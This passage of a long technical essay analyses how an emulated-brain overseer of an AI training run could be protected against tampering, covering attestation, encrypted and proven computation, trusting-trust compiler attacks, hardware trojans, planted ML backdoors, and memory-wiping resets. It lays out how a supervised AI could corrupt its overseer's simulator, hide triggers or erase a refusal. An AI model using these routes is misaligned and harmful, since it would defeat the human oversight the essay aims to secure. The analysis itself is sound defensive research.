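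Chomanski prefers to give emulations a choice of protectors. He uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, on which you are vulnerable to someone if you need something that only they can supply and they are free to withhold it. You become less vulnerable as the number of independent suppliers rises or as their discretion shrinks. Chomanski therefore proposes that emulations pay competing agencies for protection and leave the ones that fail them. An overseer probably shouldn't be free to choose its own host, since an attacker could offer it an attractive one. But a laboratory could still divide protection among organisations, leaving the hardware with one, the backups with another and the fingerprints with a third, so that no single intruder could both change the overseer and hide the change.

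Whether an emulated overseer is more exposed than a human one depends on the attacker's access. Against an attacker who can only send messages, the emulation is probably the safer choice, because it faces much the same lies as a person and keeps far better records. If the attacker has stolen a copy of the emulation, the advantage shifts towards the person. An attacker with software on the host could corrupt a human engineer's screen and steal her key, but she would still know what she had decided and could tell somebody.

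## Theory of what an emulation can verify about its own computer

An emulated overseer has to run any inspection on the computer it distrusts. Suppose the overseer in the training run asks for a hash of the simulator's code to compare with the one it remembers approving. The host reads the file, computes the hash and displays it to the overseer's simulated eyes. A corrupted host could display the expected hash whatever the file contained, or display the true hash and alter the overseer's memory of the approved one.

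### Why checks from inside prove so little

Computer scientists have worked on a closely related problem since 1974, when Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg set out conditions under which a program can stand in for a whole computer. Such a program, called a virtual machine monitor or hypervisor, sits between the hardware and a guest program. Popek and Goldberg required the guest to behave as it would on the real machine, apart from differences in timing and available memory. They also required the processor to execute most of the guest's instructions directly, and the monitor to keep control of the machine's resources.

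The difficult instructions are the "sensitive" ones, which change a program's share of memory or the processor's mode, or give results that depend on either. For example, an instruction that returns a physical memory address could reveal that the guest is not where it appears to be. Popek and Goldberg proved that engineers can build a monitor if every sensitive instruction "traps", meaning that the processor stops and hands control to the monitor whenever a guest tries to use it. The monitor then works out the result the real machine would have produced and returns it to the guest. Some computers did not meet this condition, including the PDP-10, which had an instruction that changed the processor's mode without trapping.

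A brain simulator doesn't need traps, because it computes every step of the emulation itself. The overseer has no equivalent of the PDP-10's loophole because it never sends an instruction to the processor.

Guri (2025), in *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor*, considers a monitor that reproduces everything the guest can observe and adds no delay. The guest then makes the same observations at the same times as it would on the real machine. Any test it runs is a function of those observations and their times, so the test gives the same answer in both cases. This includes an overseer's introspection, since a feeling that something is wrong is part of the state x(t), which the simulator also computes.

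Encrypting information inside a simulation doesn't hide it from whoever runs the simulation. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, imagine a simulated scientist, Alice, who tries this. The simulators can pause her world, take the information before she encrypts it and send it through a different circuit that leaves out the encryption. They can also substitute their own keys and data. This works even if the simulation runs on a quantum computer. On an ordinary computer, which an emulation would probably use, the simulators can copy everything without disturbing it. The host could therefore read a signing key that an emulated overseer had memorised.

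These arguments show that an overseer can't prove its host is honest. They leave open whether it might sometimes catch a dishonest one.

### Clues to a false layer

Guri also proved that no perfect monitor can exist on a finite machine. A perfect monitor would have to let a guest run a second copy of the monitor, which would have to allow a third, and so on. Each copy uses some memory, so eventually a launch fails or the monitor spends extra time hiding the failure, and either would reveal the monitor. The proof concerns a monitor that must fool every possible program. An attacker only has to fool one overseer, which is unlikely to run nested hypervisors, so the result is less reassuring than it seems.

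The practical evidence is stronger. In *Compatibility is Not Transparency*, Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues argued that hiding a monitor from a determined guest is infeasible. They wrote a program that measured the size of a small table of recently used memory addresses kept by the processor. The program then measured the table again while repeatedly triggering the monitor. The table appeared smaller the second time because the monitor was using some of the entries. They also suggested running two threads at once, one repeating a harmless instruction and the other repeating an instruction that the monitor must handle. Over time, the ratio between the two counts reveals the monitor.

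A monitor could try to hide these differences by controlling the guest's clocks, but it would then have to get every relative speed right. Garfinkel and colleagues estimate that simulating a computer accurately to the clock cycle takes about 25,000 times the normal running time, compared with about ten times for emulators that reproduce only its logic. The guest can also use messages from the outside world as clocks. Malware already exploits such differences, and *Emulation-Completeness of Programming Languages* (2026) cites samples that detect an analyst's test environment and change their behaviour.

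An emulated overseer would find this harder because it always has a simulator underneath it. It learns nothing from detecting a layer unless it can also tell whether that layer is the approved one. Its designers could give it instruments for measuring the hardware, but the readings would still reach it through the simulator. Garfinkel and colleagues also set aside monitors that modify the guest's code to disable a detector, because this requires advance knowledge of the detector. A host that could edit an overseer might not need that knowledge, since it could wait until the overseer became suspicious and then remove the suspicion.

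Mistakes could still expose an attacker. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard compare them to the errors in video games that let solid objects pass through each other. But they also point out that people in a simulation can't detect a uniform slowdown, because they can only compare one process with another. If a hidden layer slowed the training-run overseer and its surroundings by 10 per cent, a two-hour review would take two hours and twelve minutes. The overseer would not notice, but someone at the company who timed the review might.

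### How an outsider can check the host

An outsider can use much better tools than a watch, such as the hash function H that guards would use on the stored files. Its output is often 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. Another tool is a digital signature. The signer uses a private key to sign a message, and anyone with only the matching public key can confirm the signature but can't produce one.

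Measured start-up uses hashes to record what a computer loads. A security chip contains a register that starts at zero each time the machine restarts. Before each piece of software runs, the software already running computes its hash, called a measurement, and passes it to the chip. The chip then updates the register:

new = H(old, measurement)

Suppose the overseer's computer loads its firmware, operating system, simulator and last night's snapshot, with measurements m1 to m4. The register goes through these values:

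r1 = H(0, m1)

r2 = H(r1, m2)

r3 = H(r2, m3)

r4 = H(r3, m4)

If the supervised AI has replaced the simulator, the operating system measures the replacement before starting it, and r3 no longer matches the approved value. Once the false simulator is running, it can add more measurements but can't erase the one already made of it. It would have to find a measurement that returned the register to the approved value, which a good hash function makes impractical. If the AI had also replaced the operating system, the firmware would have recorded that. But nothing measures the first code that runs. That code and the security chip are the root of trust, and if they are compromised, none of the measurements that depend on them can be trusted.

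Remote attestation turns the register into evidence for someone elsewhere. In the training run it could work like this:

1. A verifier, which is a small computer that the supervised AI can't reach, sends the overseer's machine a new random number.
2. The security chip signs a report containing the random number, the register's value and the public half of the overseer's approval key.
3. The verifier checks the signature using the chip maker's records, and checks the random number. An old report would contain an old number.
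4. The verifier computes the value it expects, using published measurements for the software and the snapshot's hash from the night before, and compares it with the register.
5. If everything matches, the verifier tells the training machines to accept approvals signed with that key.

The report includes the approval key because the AI might otherwise get an untouched machine to answer the challenge while a tampered overseer elsewhere signed the approval. The private half of the key must also stay inside the approved machine.

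Measuring a whole brain looks feasible. If 40,000 chips each hashed their share of a four-petabyte snapshot at one gigabyte per second, the job would take about 100 seconds.

All of this informs the company, but the overseer learns the result only through its host, which brings back the original problem. The company could help slightly by encrypting the snapshot and releasing the decryption key only after a valid report. An overseer that woke up would then have some reason to think its machine had passed, but it could not rule out that somebody had stolen a decrypted copy and was running that.

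### What a valid report leaves open

A hash identifies the simulator but doesn't show that it works properly. If the approved version contains a flaw, every uncompromised machine running it will still produce the expected hash.

The report also describes the computer only as it was at start-up, so it doesn't reveal a later attack on the running machine. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use, and *PowerAlert* (2017) discusses it as a weakness of earlier checking schemes. The gap matters more for an overseer than for most software, because the overseer's opinions are in its running state, and nobody can publish the correct hash of that state in advance. The company might check for tampering by replaying the overseer's inputs from the snapshot and comparing the results.

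Finally, an overseer can read false test scores even if both it and its computer are sound. The testers could sign their results, and the attested software could reject anything unsigned. An attacker would then target the testers' computers, so those would need the same protection.

### Replacing the secret key with a clock

Remote attestation depends on a secret inside the chip. Doku and Dinda point out in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) that once an attacker has a device's secrets, no cryptographic method can show whether the device is still infected. Someone with physical access may also be able to forge attestation reports.

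Doku and Dinda rely on timing instead. They restore a small computer to a saved state, and a device outside it sends a random challenge and starts a clock. The computer must calculate

H(v) = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ) · xⁱ (mod p)

where vᵢ is the i-th word in its memory, the sᵢ and x come from the random challenge, ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit, and p is a prime. Every word affects the answer. Malicious code that wants to survive has to move to slower storage while the calculation passes over its usual place, and the delays add up. On a small ARM processor, 500 passes over 192 kilobytes took about ten seconds, and the test could detect a single malicious instruction.

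At that rate, one such device would need over 6,000 years to check four petabytes, and 40,000 working in parallel would need about two months. Data-centre chips are much faster, so the check could take far less time. *SAGE* (2022), which applies timed checks to graphics processors, lists some requirements that are harder to meet. The checking code must already be as fast as possible, because an attacker with a faster version could use the time saved to forge the answer. The code must also occupy the whole chip, so the overseer would presumably have to stop during the check.

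The speed requirement is worrying if the attacker is an AI that writes better code than the defenders. Doku and Dinda address this by proving that, in a simplified model of a computer, any correct calculation takes a minimum number of clock cycles. Real chips may have shortcuts that the model leaves out. The verifier also has to have physical possession of the machine, so this method suits a company guarding its own overseer better than an outsider checking on the company.

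### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption instead hides a computation from the host that runs it. If someone encrypts 4 and 5, a server can add the encrypted numbers without being able to decrypt them, and whoever holds the key can decrypt the result to get 9. *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), from the newsletter Dragonsphere Report, whose author admits to having little relevant training, suggested using this to prevent the torture of emulations.

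The attack on Alice doesn't work here, because the encryption happens outside the host and the key never enters it. A thief could copy and run the encrypted overseer but couldn't read its verdicts, which would make rehearsal much harder.

Computing on encrypted data is still very slow, although it is getting faster. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 366.4 seconds to process an encrypted 128-token input (about a hundred words) with a fairly small language model on one H100 chip. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for the same model and input length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. One H100 could probably process the unencrypted input in about ten milliseconds, since reading the model's weights from memory takes around five. TurboFHE on one H100 would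 therefore be roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation. The slowdown is smaller for simpler tasks. *mmFHE* (2026) reports slowdowns of 434 and 425 times for analysing encrypted sensor readings for vital signs and gestures, excluding preparatory work.

An emulation would be a harder case than these language models. Fan and colleagues encrypt the user's input but leave the model's weights readable, whereas an overseer's brain parameters are among the most important things to hide. Their method also handles only addition and multiplication directly, and replaces other functions with polynomials that are accurate over an expected range. A neuron's sudden firing at a threshold is hard to approximate with a polynomial because polynomials are smooth.

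The computer also has to refresh encrypted numbers after a limited number of multiplications, and adding chips barely speeds this up. You et al. needed 12.6 milliseconds for a refresh on four H100s and 11.5 on eight. If each simulated millisecond required one refresh, the emulation would run at less than a tenth of human speed, and the training-run overseer would be about 230 times too slow.

Encryption keeps data secret, but it doesn't force the host to run the right calculation. Fan and colleagues assume a server that follows the protocol and tries only to read the data. A hostile host could run a different calculation on the encrypted state, or restore an earlier version of it, and the decrypted answer might look normal.

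### Proofs of computation

With a proof of computation, by contrast, the host sees everything but has to supply evidence that it ran the agreed program. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main ingredients. The host first makes a commitment, a short fingerprint of a large body of data that prevents the host from changing the data later. It then proves claims about sums, such as the total input to a layer of artificial neurons. In the "sumcheck" protocol, a sum over 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds. The verifier sends a random number in each round, and a host that started with a false total will almost certainly contradict itself. A sum over a quadrillion synapses would need only about fifty rounds, though the host would have to go through all the terms.

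In the training run, the host would commit to the simulator's rule f, the morning's snapshot and the day's inputs, and then prove that the overseer's decision follows from them. The proof would cover changes to the state after start-up, which attestation misses, but it wouldn't show that f is correct or that the test scores are real.

Brains are noisy, so an emulation may need random numbers. A host that could choose them might rerun a close decision with different numbers until the overseer approved, and every run would produce a valid proof. The verifier should therefore supply the numbers after the host has committed to the inputs.

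A proof is quick to check but slow to produce. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model takes close to fifteen minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning, in which a model learns from new data, takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *DiFR* (2025) cites another system that needs 2,646 seconds per token, and repeats a judgement that such proofs are impractical for commercial use.

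Some newer results look better. Xia and colleagues list a company's claim, from a non-peer-reviewed blog post, to generate 53 tokens per second with proofs, using a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. By a rough calculation, that is about as fast as the chip could run the model without proofs. If the claim holds up, proofs would slow the model far less than the usual comparison suggests.

Faster methods check only a sample of the work. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to all of a model's internal activity in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the values along one path through the network. A full proof for the same model took 388.3 seconds. Sampling might work well against a host that replaces the whole mind with one that takes less computation to run, but it could easily miss a change to a few thousand synapses.

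### What these methods would cost for a whole brain

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, and multiplying that range by the measured slowdowns gives a crude estimate of how many chips would be needed.

| Method | Slowdown in existing tests | Chips for one emulation at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computation | 1 | 10,000 to 40,000 |
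| Encrypted, at the rate in *mmFHE* | About 430 | 4 to 17 million |
| Proof, at the fine-tuning rate in Xia and colleagues | About 1,000 | 10 to 40 million |
| Encrypted, at the language-model rate in You and colleagues | About 10,000 | 100 to 400 million |

Ten million H100s would draw about seven gigawatts, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. The overseer in the training run would need twenty times as many chips, because it runs at twenty times human speed. Protecting both secrecy and correctness would require proving that an encrypted computation was done correctly. If the slowdowns from encryption and proof multiplied, the computation could run ten million times slower.

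These figures may be too pessimistic, because the original estimate is based mainly on memory and many of the chips would have spare processing power. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard put the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. An H100 can do around 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so at the higher figure ten chips would cover the arithmetic, and 10,000 would cover it with a thousandfold overhead. But proofs also use a lot of memory. Proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total, perhaps 200 times the size of the model, and fits on one chip only because the system handles one layer at a time. A brain might be harder to divide up.

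The company could also accept a delay. With a thousandfold slowdown and no extra chips, proving a two-hour review would take about twelve weeks. Proving one randomly chosen minute would take about 17 hours, but the check would have roughly a 1 in 120 chance of covering an attack that lasted only a minute.

Xia and colleagues mention a much cheaper option, in which several providers run the same computation and a referee settles any disagreement. Using two providers would cost roughly twice as much as using one. The method works if at least one provider is honest and engineers can make different machines give identical results. Because a brain simulation is chaotic, its results would have to match to the last digit.

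## Theory of trusting a brain simulator built by the AI it will oversee

Attestation and proofs of computation don't reveal flaws in the approved simulator. This matters most when the supervised AI wrote the simulator, as it might if AI systems are writing most software by the time brain emulation is possible. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that reading the code isn't enough to rule out such flaws.

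### A change that leaves no trace in the source code

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into an executable, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. A compiler is also a program, and programmers usually compile each new version with an older one. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how a programmer can hide malicious code in this cycle.

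He started with a harmless example. In the language C, "\v" stands for the vertical tab, character number 11. When programmers first add this symbol to the compiler, they have to write the number 11 in its source code. Once they have compiled that source into an executable, they can replace the 11 in the source with "\v". Every later version gets the number from the executable that compiled it, although the number no longer appears in the source.

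Thompson then did the same with a malicious change, altering a C compiler so that the Unix login program would accept a password he knew. He also made the compiler recognise its own source code and put both alterations into any new version of itself. He could then restore the original source, and nobody who read it would find anything wrong. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes on the lecture, Thompson has confirmed that he carried out the attack internally. A colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, a slip that a more careful attacker could avoid.

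In the training run, a simulator with clean source code could compile into an executable that makes the overseer less suspicious when a certain kind of evidence arrives. Thompson added that an attacker could use any program that handles other programs, including processor microcode, and that such tampering gets harder to detect at lower levels.

### Checking one compiler with another

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) developed a test for this attack from an idea Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. The test needs a second compiler, T, which the defender has good reason to think is free of any change that would affect the test. Suppose the defender wants to check compiler A, which was supposedly produced by an older compiler, P.

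1. Repeat the process that supposedly produced A, and check that it gives the same file. A corrupted compiler can pass this step, but a failure shows that the defender doesn't control all the inputs.
2. Compile P's source code with T. The result is a new compiler, stage1 = c(s_P, T), where c stands for compiling and s_P is P's source.
3. Compile A's source code with that new compiler, which gives stage2 = c(s_A, stage1).
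4. Compare stage2 with A, bit by bit.

Stage1 and P will be different files, because T generates different machine instructions. But they come from the same source code, so they should behave in the same way. For example, two C compilers will translate a program that prints 2 + 2 into different files, and both files will print 4. A compiler's output is another program, so stage1 and P should turn A's source into exactly the same file. If P had added code to A that isn't in A's source, stage2 would lack it and the comparison would fail.

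Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that if the two files match, and certain assumptions hold, then A does what its source code specifies. He also proved that the files will match under normal conditions, so an uncorrupted compiler can pass. He tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and the widely used C compiler GCC. A small compiler called tcc failed at first, though not because of tampering. It mishandled one kind of number, and it left two spare bytes unset whenever it stored another kind. A mismatch therefore calls for investigation but doesn't prove an attack.

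The conditions look much less comfortable if one AI wrote every available tool.

| Condition | How a defender would normally meet it | If one AI wrote every tool |
|---|---|---|
| T translates P's source accurately | Choose a compiler by unrelated authors | T may make the same hidden change, so the files match |
| The computer and comparison program are honest | Use an isolated machine | The program may report a match that doesn't exist |
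| The tested file is the one that will run | Shut the system down and read its disk directly | The software that reads the disk may supply a clean copy |
| The same source always gives the same file | Fix the dates, libraries and random numbers | Frequent "innocent" mismatches may teach people to ignore them |

Wheeler thinks the defender normally has the advantage, because an attacker must put exactly the same change into every compiler the defender might pick, and the defender can pick one the attacker has never heard of. But an AI that wrote all the candidate compilers has had a chance to alter each of them.

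Critics might also object that independent programs are less independent than they seem. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that two compilers are extremely unlikely to contain the same elaborate, self-copying change by accident. That is convincing for human authors who have never met, but a single AI writing both compilers could insert the same change deliberately.

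Even a successful test shows only that the executable matches its source. Somebody still has to check that the source is harmless, and programmers have won contests by writing malicious code that looks innocent.

### Hidden changes in chips

Wheeler thought that defenders could extend his method to chips, but they would need a way to decide whether two chips are equal. This is much harder than comparing files, because even chips that no one has tampered with have small defects, and manufacturers often keep the final layout secret from the chip's designers.

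In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) tested how well inspection works by comparing electron microscope images of four chips with their design files. They couldn't alter finished chips, so one member of the team altered the designs instead (Innovations Report, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*). The others found 37 of the 40 differences among about 3.4 million cells, the small standard blocks that carry out logical operations. They found every difference on the three chips with larger features, but on the 28-nanometre chip they missed three of the six cells that their colleague had replaced with others. The software also raised 360 false alarms on that chip.

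Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same images with a better method and missed none of the changes. But they also found pairs of cells that do opposite things but look the same in the images. They used such cells to design a change to a small open-source processor that would give an attacker privileges the processor should refuse. The kind of inspection used in the 2022 study would not have revealed it. More expensive imaging might tell some of these cells apart, and designers can avoid them with little overhead.

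Inspecting an overseer's hardware this way would be slow. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to image just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, one microscope would take about three and a half years to image a single H100, which measures roughly 814 square millimetres and has much finer features. The process also destroys the chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a factory could alter only some of the chips in a batch, so finding no alterations in a sample doesn't show that the rest are unaltered. If an attacker had altered 400 of an overseer's 40,000 chips, destroying 100 at random would have about a 63 per cent chance of including an altered one.

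Both inspection studies assume the original design is safe and the attack happens afterwards. If the supervised AI designed the chip, or wrote the design software, the chip could match its design perfectly and still contain the attack. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited control over manufacturing.

### What a proof about the simulator could cover

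The simulator's core may be small enough for a much stronger check. Its job is to apply the rule f to every neuron at every step, and the rule could be quite short. In a widely used simplification, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a neuron's voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

where I(t) is the current arriving from other cells, R is the cell's resistance, V_rest is its voltage when nothing is happening, and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. If we measure V from its resting value and combine the constants, a computer can advance the neuron one step at a time with

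V(t+1) = r·V(t) + w(t)

where r is the fraction of voltage that survives each step and w(t) is the new input.

Suppose the threshold is 1, r is 0.5 and the voltage starts at zero. With a steady input of 0.6, the voltage goes 0.6, 0.9, 1.05, and the neuron fires on the third step. With a steady input of 0.4, it goes 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75, and a short proof shows that the neuron never fires. If the voltage is at most 0.8, the next value is at most 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8, so it can never reach 1. A tester could not be certain of this even after running a billion steps.

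Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to programs, using software that checks every step of the proof. *Computational Logic for Biomedicine and Neurosciences* (2020) describes proofs of four properties of such neurons and small circuits in the proof assistant Coq. The proofs hold for inputs of any length, which could not be handled by automatic methods that explore a model's possible states. *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq* (2025) continues this work in Coq, now renamed Rocq.

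For an overseer, engineers would write a precise specification of f and then prove that the compiled simulator computes f for every state and input. A hidden trigger is a state or input on which the program departs from f, so the proof would rule out any trigger, however rare. There are precedents at a useful scale. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that about 10,000 lines of C do what the specification requires. Later proofs covered the executable, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The paper also describes CompCert, a C compiler proved to preserve the meaning of the programs it translates.

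A leaky integrate-and-fire core would probably be shorter than seL4. The exoself, the body and environment simulators, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips would be much longer, and an attacker could exploit any of these that the proof left out. Real neurons are also more complicated than the leaky model, which researchers choose partly because it suits verification. The more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model reproduces more of what neurons do. A simulator for a thinking person would also need rules for learning and brain chemistry.

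The proof would show how neurons change from step to step, but not what the whole mind will decide. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes how the number of states explodes even in efforts to verify networks far smaller than a brain. The proof also would not show that f accurately describes the person. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, defines a simulation as adequate if using it in place of the original gives almost the same expected value. Adequacy therefore depends on what people want from the overseer, which is hard to write as a specification. An AI that helped to choose f could favour a version slightly less cautious than the real brain, and the proof would still be valid.

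### Hidden triggers in the brain parameters

The parameters of an emulated brain take up petabytes, so nobody could read through them. Machine learning would probably estimate many of the connection strengths, and whoever runs that process could hide changes in them.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns a model that works well but contains a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few unimportant digits. An overseer with an equivalent flaw would approve a bad training stage because of a few odd details in a report.

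They proved two main results. The first applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The altered model behaves normally unless the input contains a signature made with the attacker's key. A guard who can only query the model can't find even one input on which it differs from the original, because doing so would require forging a signature. The guard might notice the part that checks signatures if they can read the model's parameters.

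The second result covers guards who can read everything, including the training data. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers at the start. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honest one in two cases. The proof for a method called Random Fourier Features assumes that a problem related to high-dimensional lattices is hard, and the proof for a simple neural network assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

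Neither network resembles a brain, and I don't think the second result carries over directly to one. A brain model also has to match the scan. A signature checker would need neurons or connections that don't appear in the images, unless the attacker could build it by adjusting connection strengths alone. But the first result is general enough to show that a model's good behaviour under questioning can't rule out tampering by a builder under suspicion.

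The simulator's security depends heavily on who runs the fitting. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence only the labels, the answers that training treats as correct. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn the attacker's secret rule from the labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. The protection disappears if the attacker can choose the starting random numbers or write the parameters directly.

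This suggests that people should fit an emulation on computers they control, using their own random numbers, even if they have to accept data that an AI has processed. They would still need examples of the trigger to reconstruct it, and they might not have any.

Researchers have proposed several other defences:

- The builder could prove that it ran the agreed training with random numbers chosen by someone else. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this works when the builder supplies only computing power. It doesn't help much if the builder also supplies the expertise and designs the method.
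- The owner could train the model a little further in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. The signature-based kind can survive this.
- The owner could add random noise to every input. This can work if the owner knows how large the attacker's alterations are, but an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it.
- The owner could avoid relying on any single answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it.

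The last approach uses an idea that is easy to see with a linear function, for which f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). Because x may contain a trigger, the owner picks a random r and asks for f(x + r) and f(r) instead, so each question looks random. The method depends on the correct answers having this kind of structure, and no one knows of any in a person's judgement about whether to approve an AI training stage.

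### Why matching a brain recording is not enough

Engineers would certainly test an emulation against recordings of real brains. For instance, they could show the same images to a living person and the simulated visual system, then compare the activity. This should catch many unintentional mistakes. A contributor to a discussion on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, suggested that if you are reasonably smart and can't find any expected differences in small columns of neurons, the whole simulation may well be faithful. The contributor also worried that an AI might somehow manage "to 'not know' about inconvenient divergences".

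Such tests are unlikely to detect rare triggers. If an emulation passes a million randomly chosen tests, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than three in a million inputs of the same kind. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. A trigger as simple as one particular 64-bit pattern would appear by chance about once in 18 billion billion tries, but the attacker could send it whenever it was needed.

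Checking the emulation against recordings of the person's brain has its own weaknesses. Because brains are noisy, engineers must accept some mismatch between the two, and a small malicious change can fall within that margin. The recordings would also come from a person who had not yet done the overseer's job, so they could show how she responded to faces or stories, but not how she would respond to evidence about an AI that didn't exist when she was scanned.

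### Which remedies survive a single builder

Old tools are attractive because their makers could hardly have planned an attack on software that didn't exist. Wheeler recommends using a compiler and computer from long before the program under test, preferably from protected original copies, so that nobody can have altered them since. The old compiler can be slow, and it only has to compile the new compiler's parent. A clever AI could still write new source code that exploits a flaw in the old compiler, so obscure tools would be safer than well-known ones.

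Old hardware would be too slow to run an overseer, but it could check samples of the emulation's computation. If a brain needs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, a processor that does a billion per second would take between one day and four months to replay one second of thought. Using recorded signals from the rest of the brain, it could recompute a millionth of that second's activity in ten seconds at most. These checks would expose new chips that often calculate wrongly, but would probably miss a chip that misbehaved only once.

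Reproducible builds let anyone repeat a compilation and get an identical file. This makes it possible to detect whether an attacker has swapped the executable afterwards, a realistic danger because attackers have compromised real build systems. It doesn't reveal Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. Using several independent builders can help with that, but three companies aren't independent if they all ask the same AI to write their tools. Builders could also repeat the fitting of the brain parameters from the same images and shared random numbers, but each of them would then hold a copy of the overseer that could be stolen.

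Machine-checked proofs have a different advantage, which is that nobody has to trust their author. The difficult parts of verification are writing the specification and finding the proof, and AI is getting better at finding proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) uses language models to help generate proofs for systems such as seL4. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), a language model wrote the entire correctness proof for one stage of a compiler. The supervised AI could therefore write both the simulator and its proof, and a small proof checker that people understand could reject any invalid step.

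That program, usually called the kernel, then becomes part of the root of trust. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a soundness bug in the kernel can let someone prove a false statement. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), an OpenAI model helped find one such bug in Lean, a popular proof assistant, and AI testing found three more. An OpenAI agent used one of those to produce two separate proofs of a contradiction. The developers fixed them all, but a hostile AI that found such a bug would have no reason to report it.

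Other failures come from the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that a bug in an older version of Lean had let through at least three invalid proofs by an AI system. It also describes a shortcut that accepts the result of running compiled code. A proof that uses this shortcut depends on the whole compiler, so Thompson's problem applies to it too.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemical essay, applies Thompson's argument to AI-written mathematics and concludes that automation has only hidden the need for trust. I think this goes too far. A sound kernel rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it, so people have to trust far less than if they relied on the AI's word. They can reduce the risk further by running the proof through several checkers written by different people. An old version of a checker can't contain a trap for a simulator written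 later, but it may contain bugs that have since become public.

People must also read the statement that the AI has proved. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses that the kernel checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether its conclusion is what people meant. A proof that the simulator computes f correctly "for all ordinary inputs" would be worthless if the AI had defined "ordinary" to exclude the trigger.

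### Could untrustworthy emulations build trustworthy ones?

People might not have to rely on the supervised AI to build the simulator. In 2012, Shulman asked whether early emulations that nobody fully trusts could help make better ones. He thought the first useful emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs, gradually altered to work better. A company that waited for trustworthy emulations could lose a huge competitive advantage, so a long wait would make it more likely that somebody deployed untrustworthy ones. Untrusted emulations might shorten the wait by doing the research quickly.

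People would have to supervise the emulations to prevent escape or sabotage, which would slow the work. Suppose a project would take a human team 100 weeks, and emulations can work a hundred times faster. If five of those weeks are checking that people must do at their own speed, and the emulations do the other 95 weeks' worth in about one week, the project takes about six weeks. That is about 17 times faster than the human team. If the checking took twenty weeks, the project would be less than five times faster. Shulman argued that the gains could still be large.

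The amount of checking needed depends on the task. An untrusted emulation could write a proof about the simulator, because a proof checker's kernel can verify it quickly. The emulation could also build a second compiler for Wheeler's test, which would be valuable if the supervised AI had no influence on the compiler's design. Fitting the brain parameters is much riskier to delegate, because supervisors have no reliable way to recognise a bad result.

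The untrusted emulations would also need a simulator to run on. If the supervised AI built that simulator, a hidden flaw in it could affect their judgement while they inspected its replacement, and they might unknowingly pass the flaw on. Thompson's compiler similarly copied its hidden changes into new versions of itself. Stopping the flaw from spreading requires at least one part that the AI didn't influence, such as an old compiler or a proof checker that people wrote themselves.

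## Theory of resetting an overseer and deleting its memory

An overseer can lose its memory of recent events even if the simulator is sound. Suppose the overseer in the training run reads a plan, notices that the test scores look too regular, and refuses to approve the next stage. An attacker who controls the host then crashes the machine and restarts it from the previous night's snapshot. The restarted overseer does not remember the plan, the scores or its refusal.

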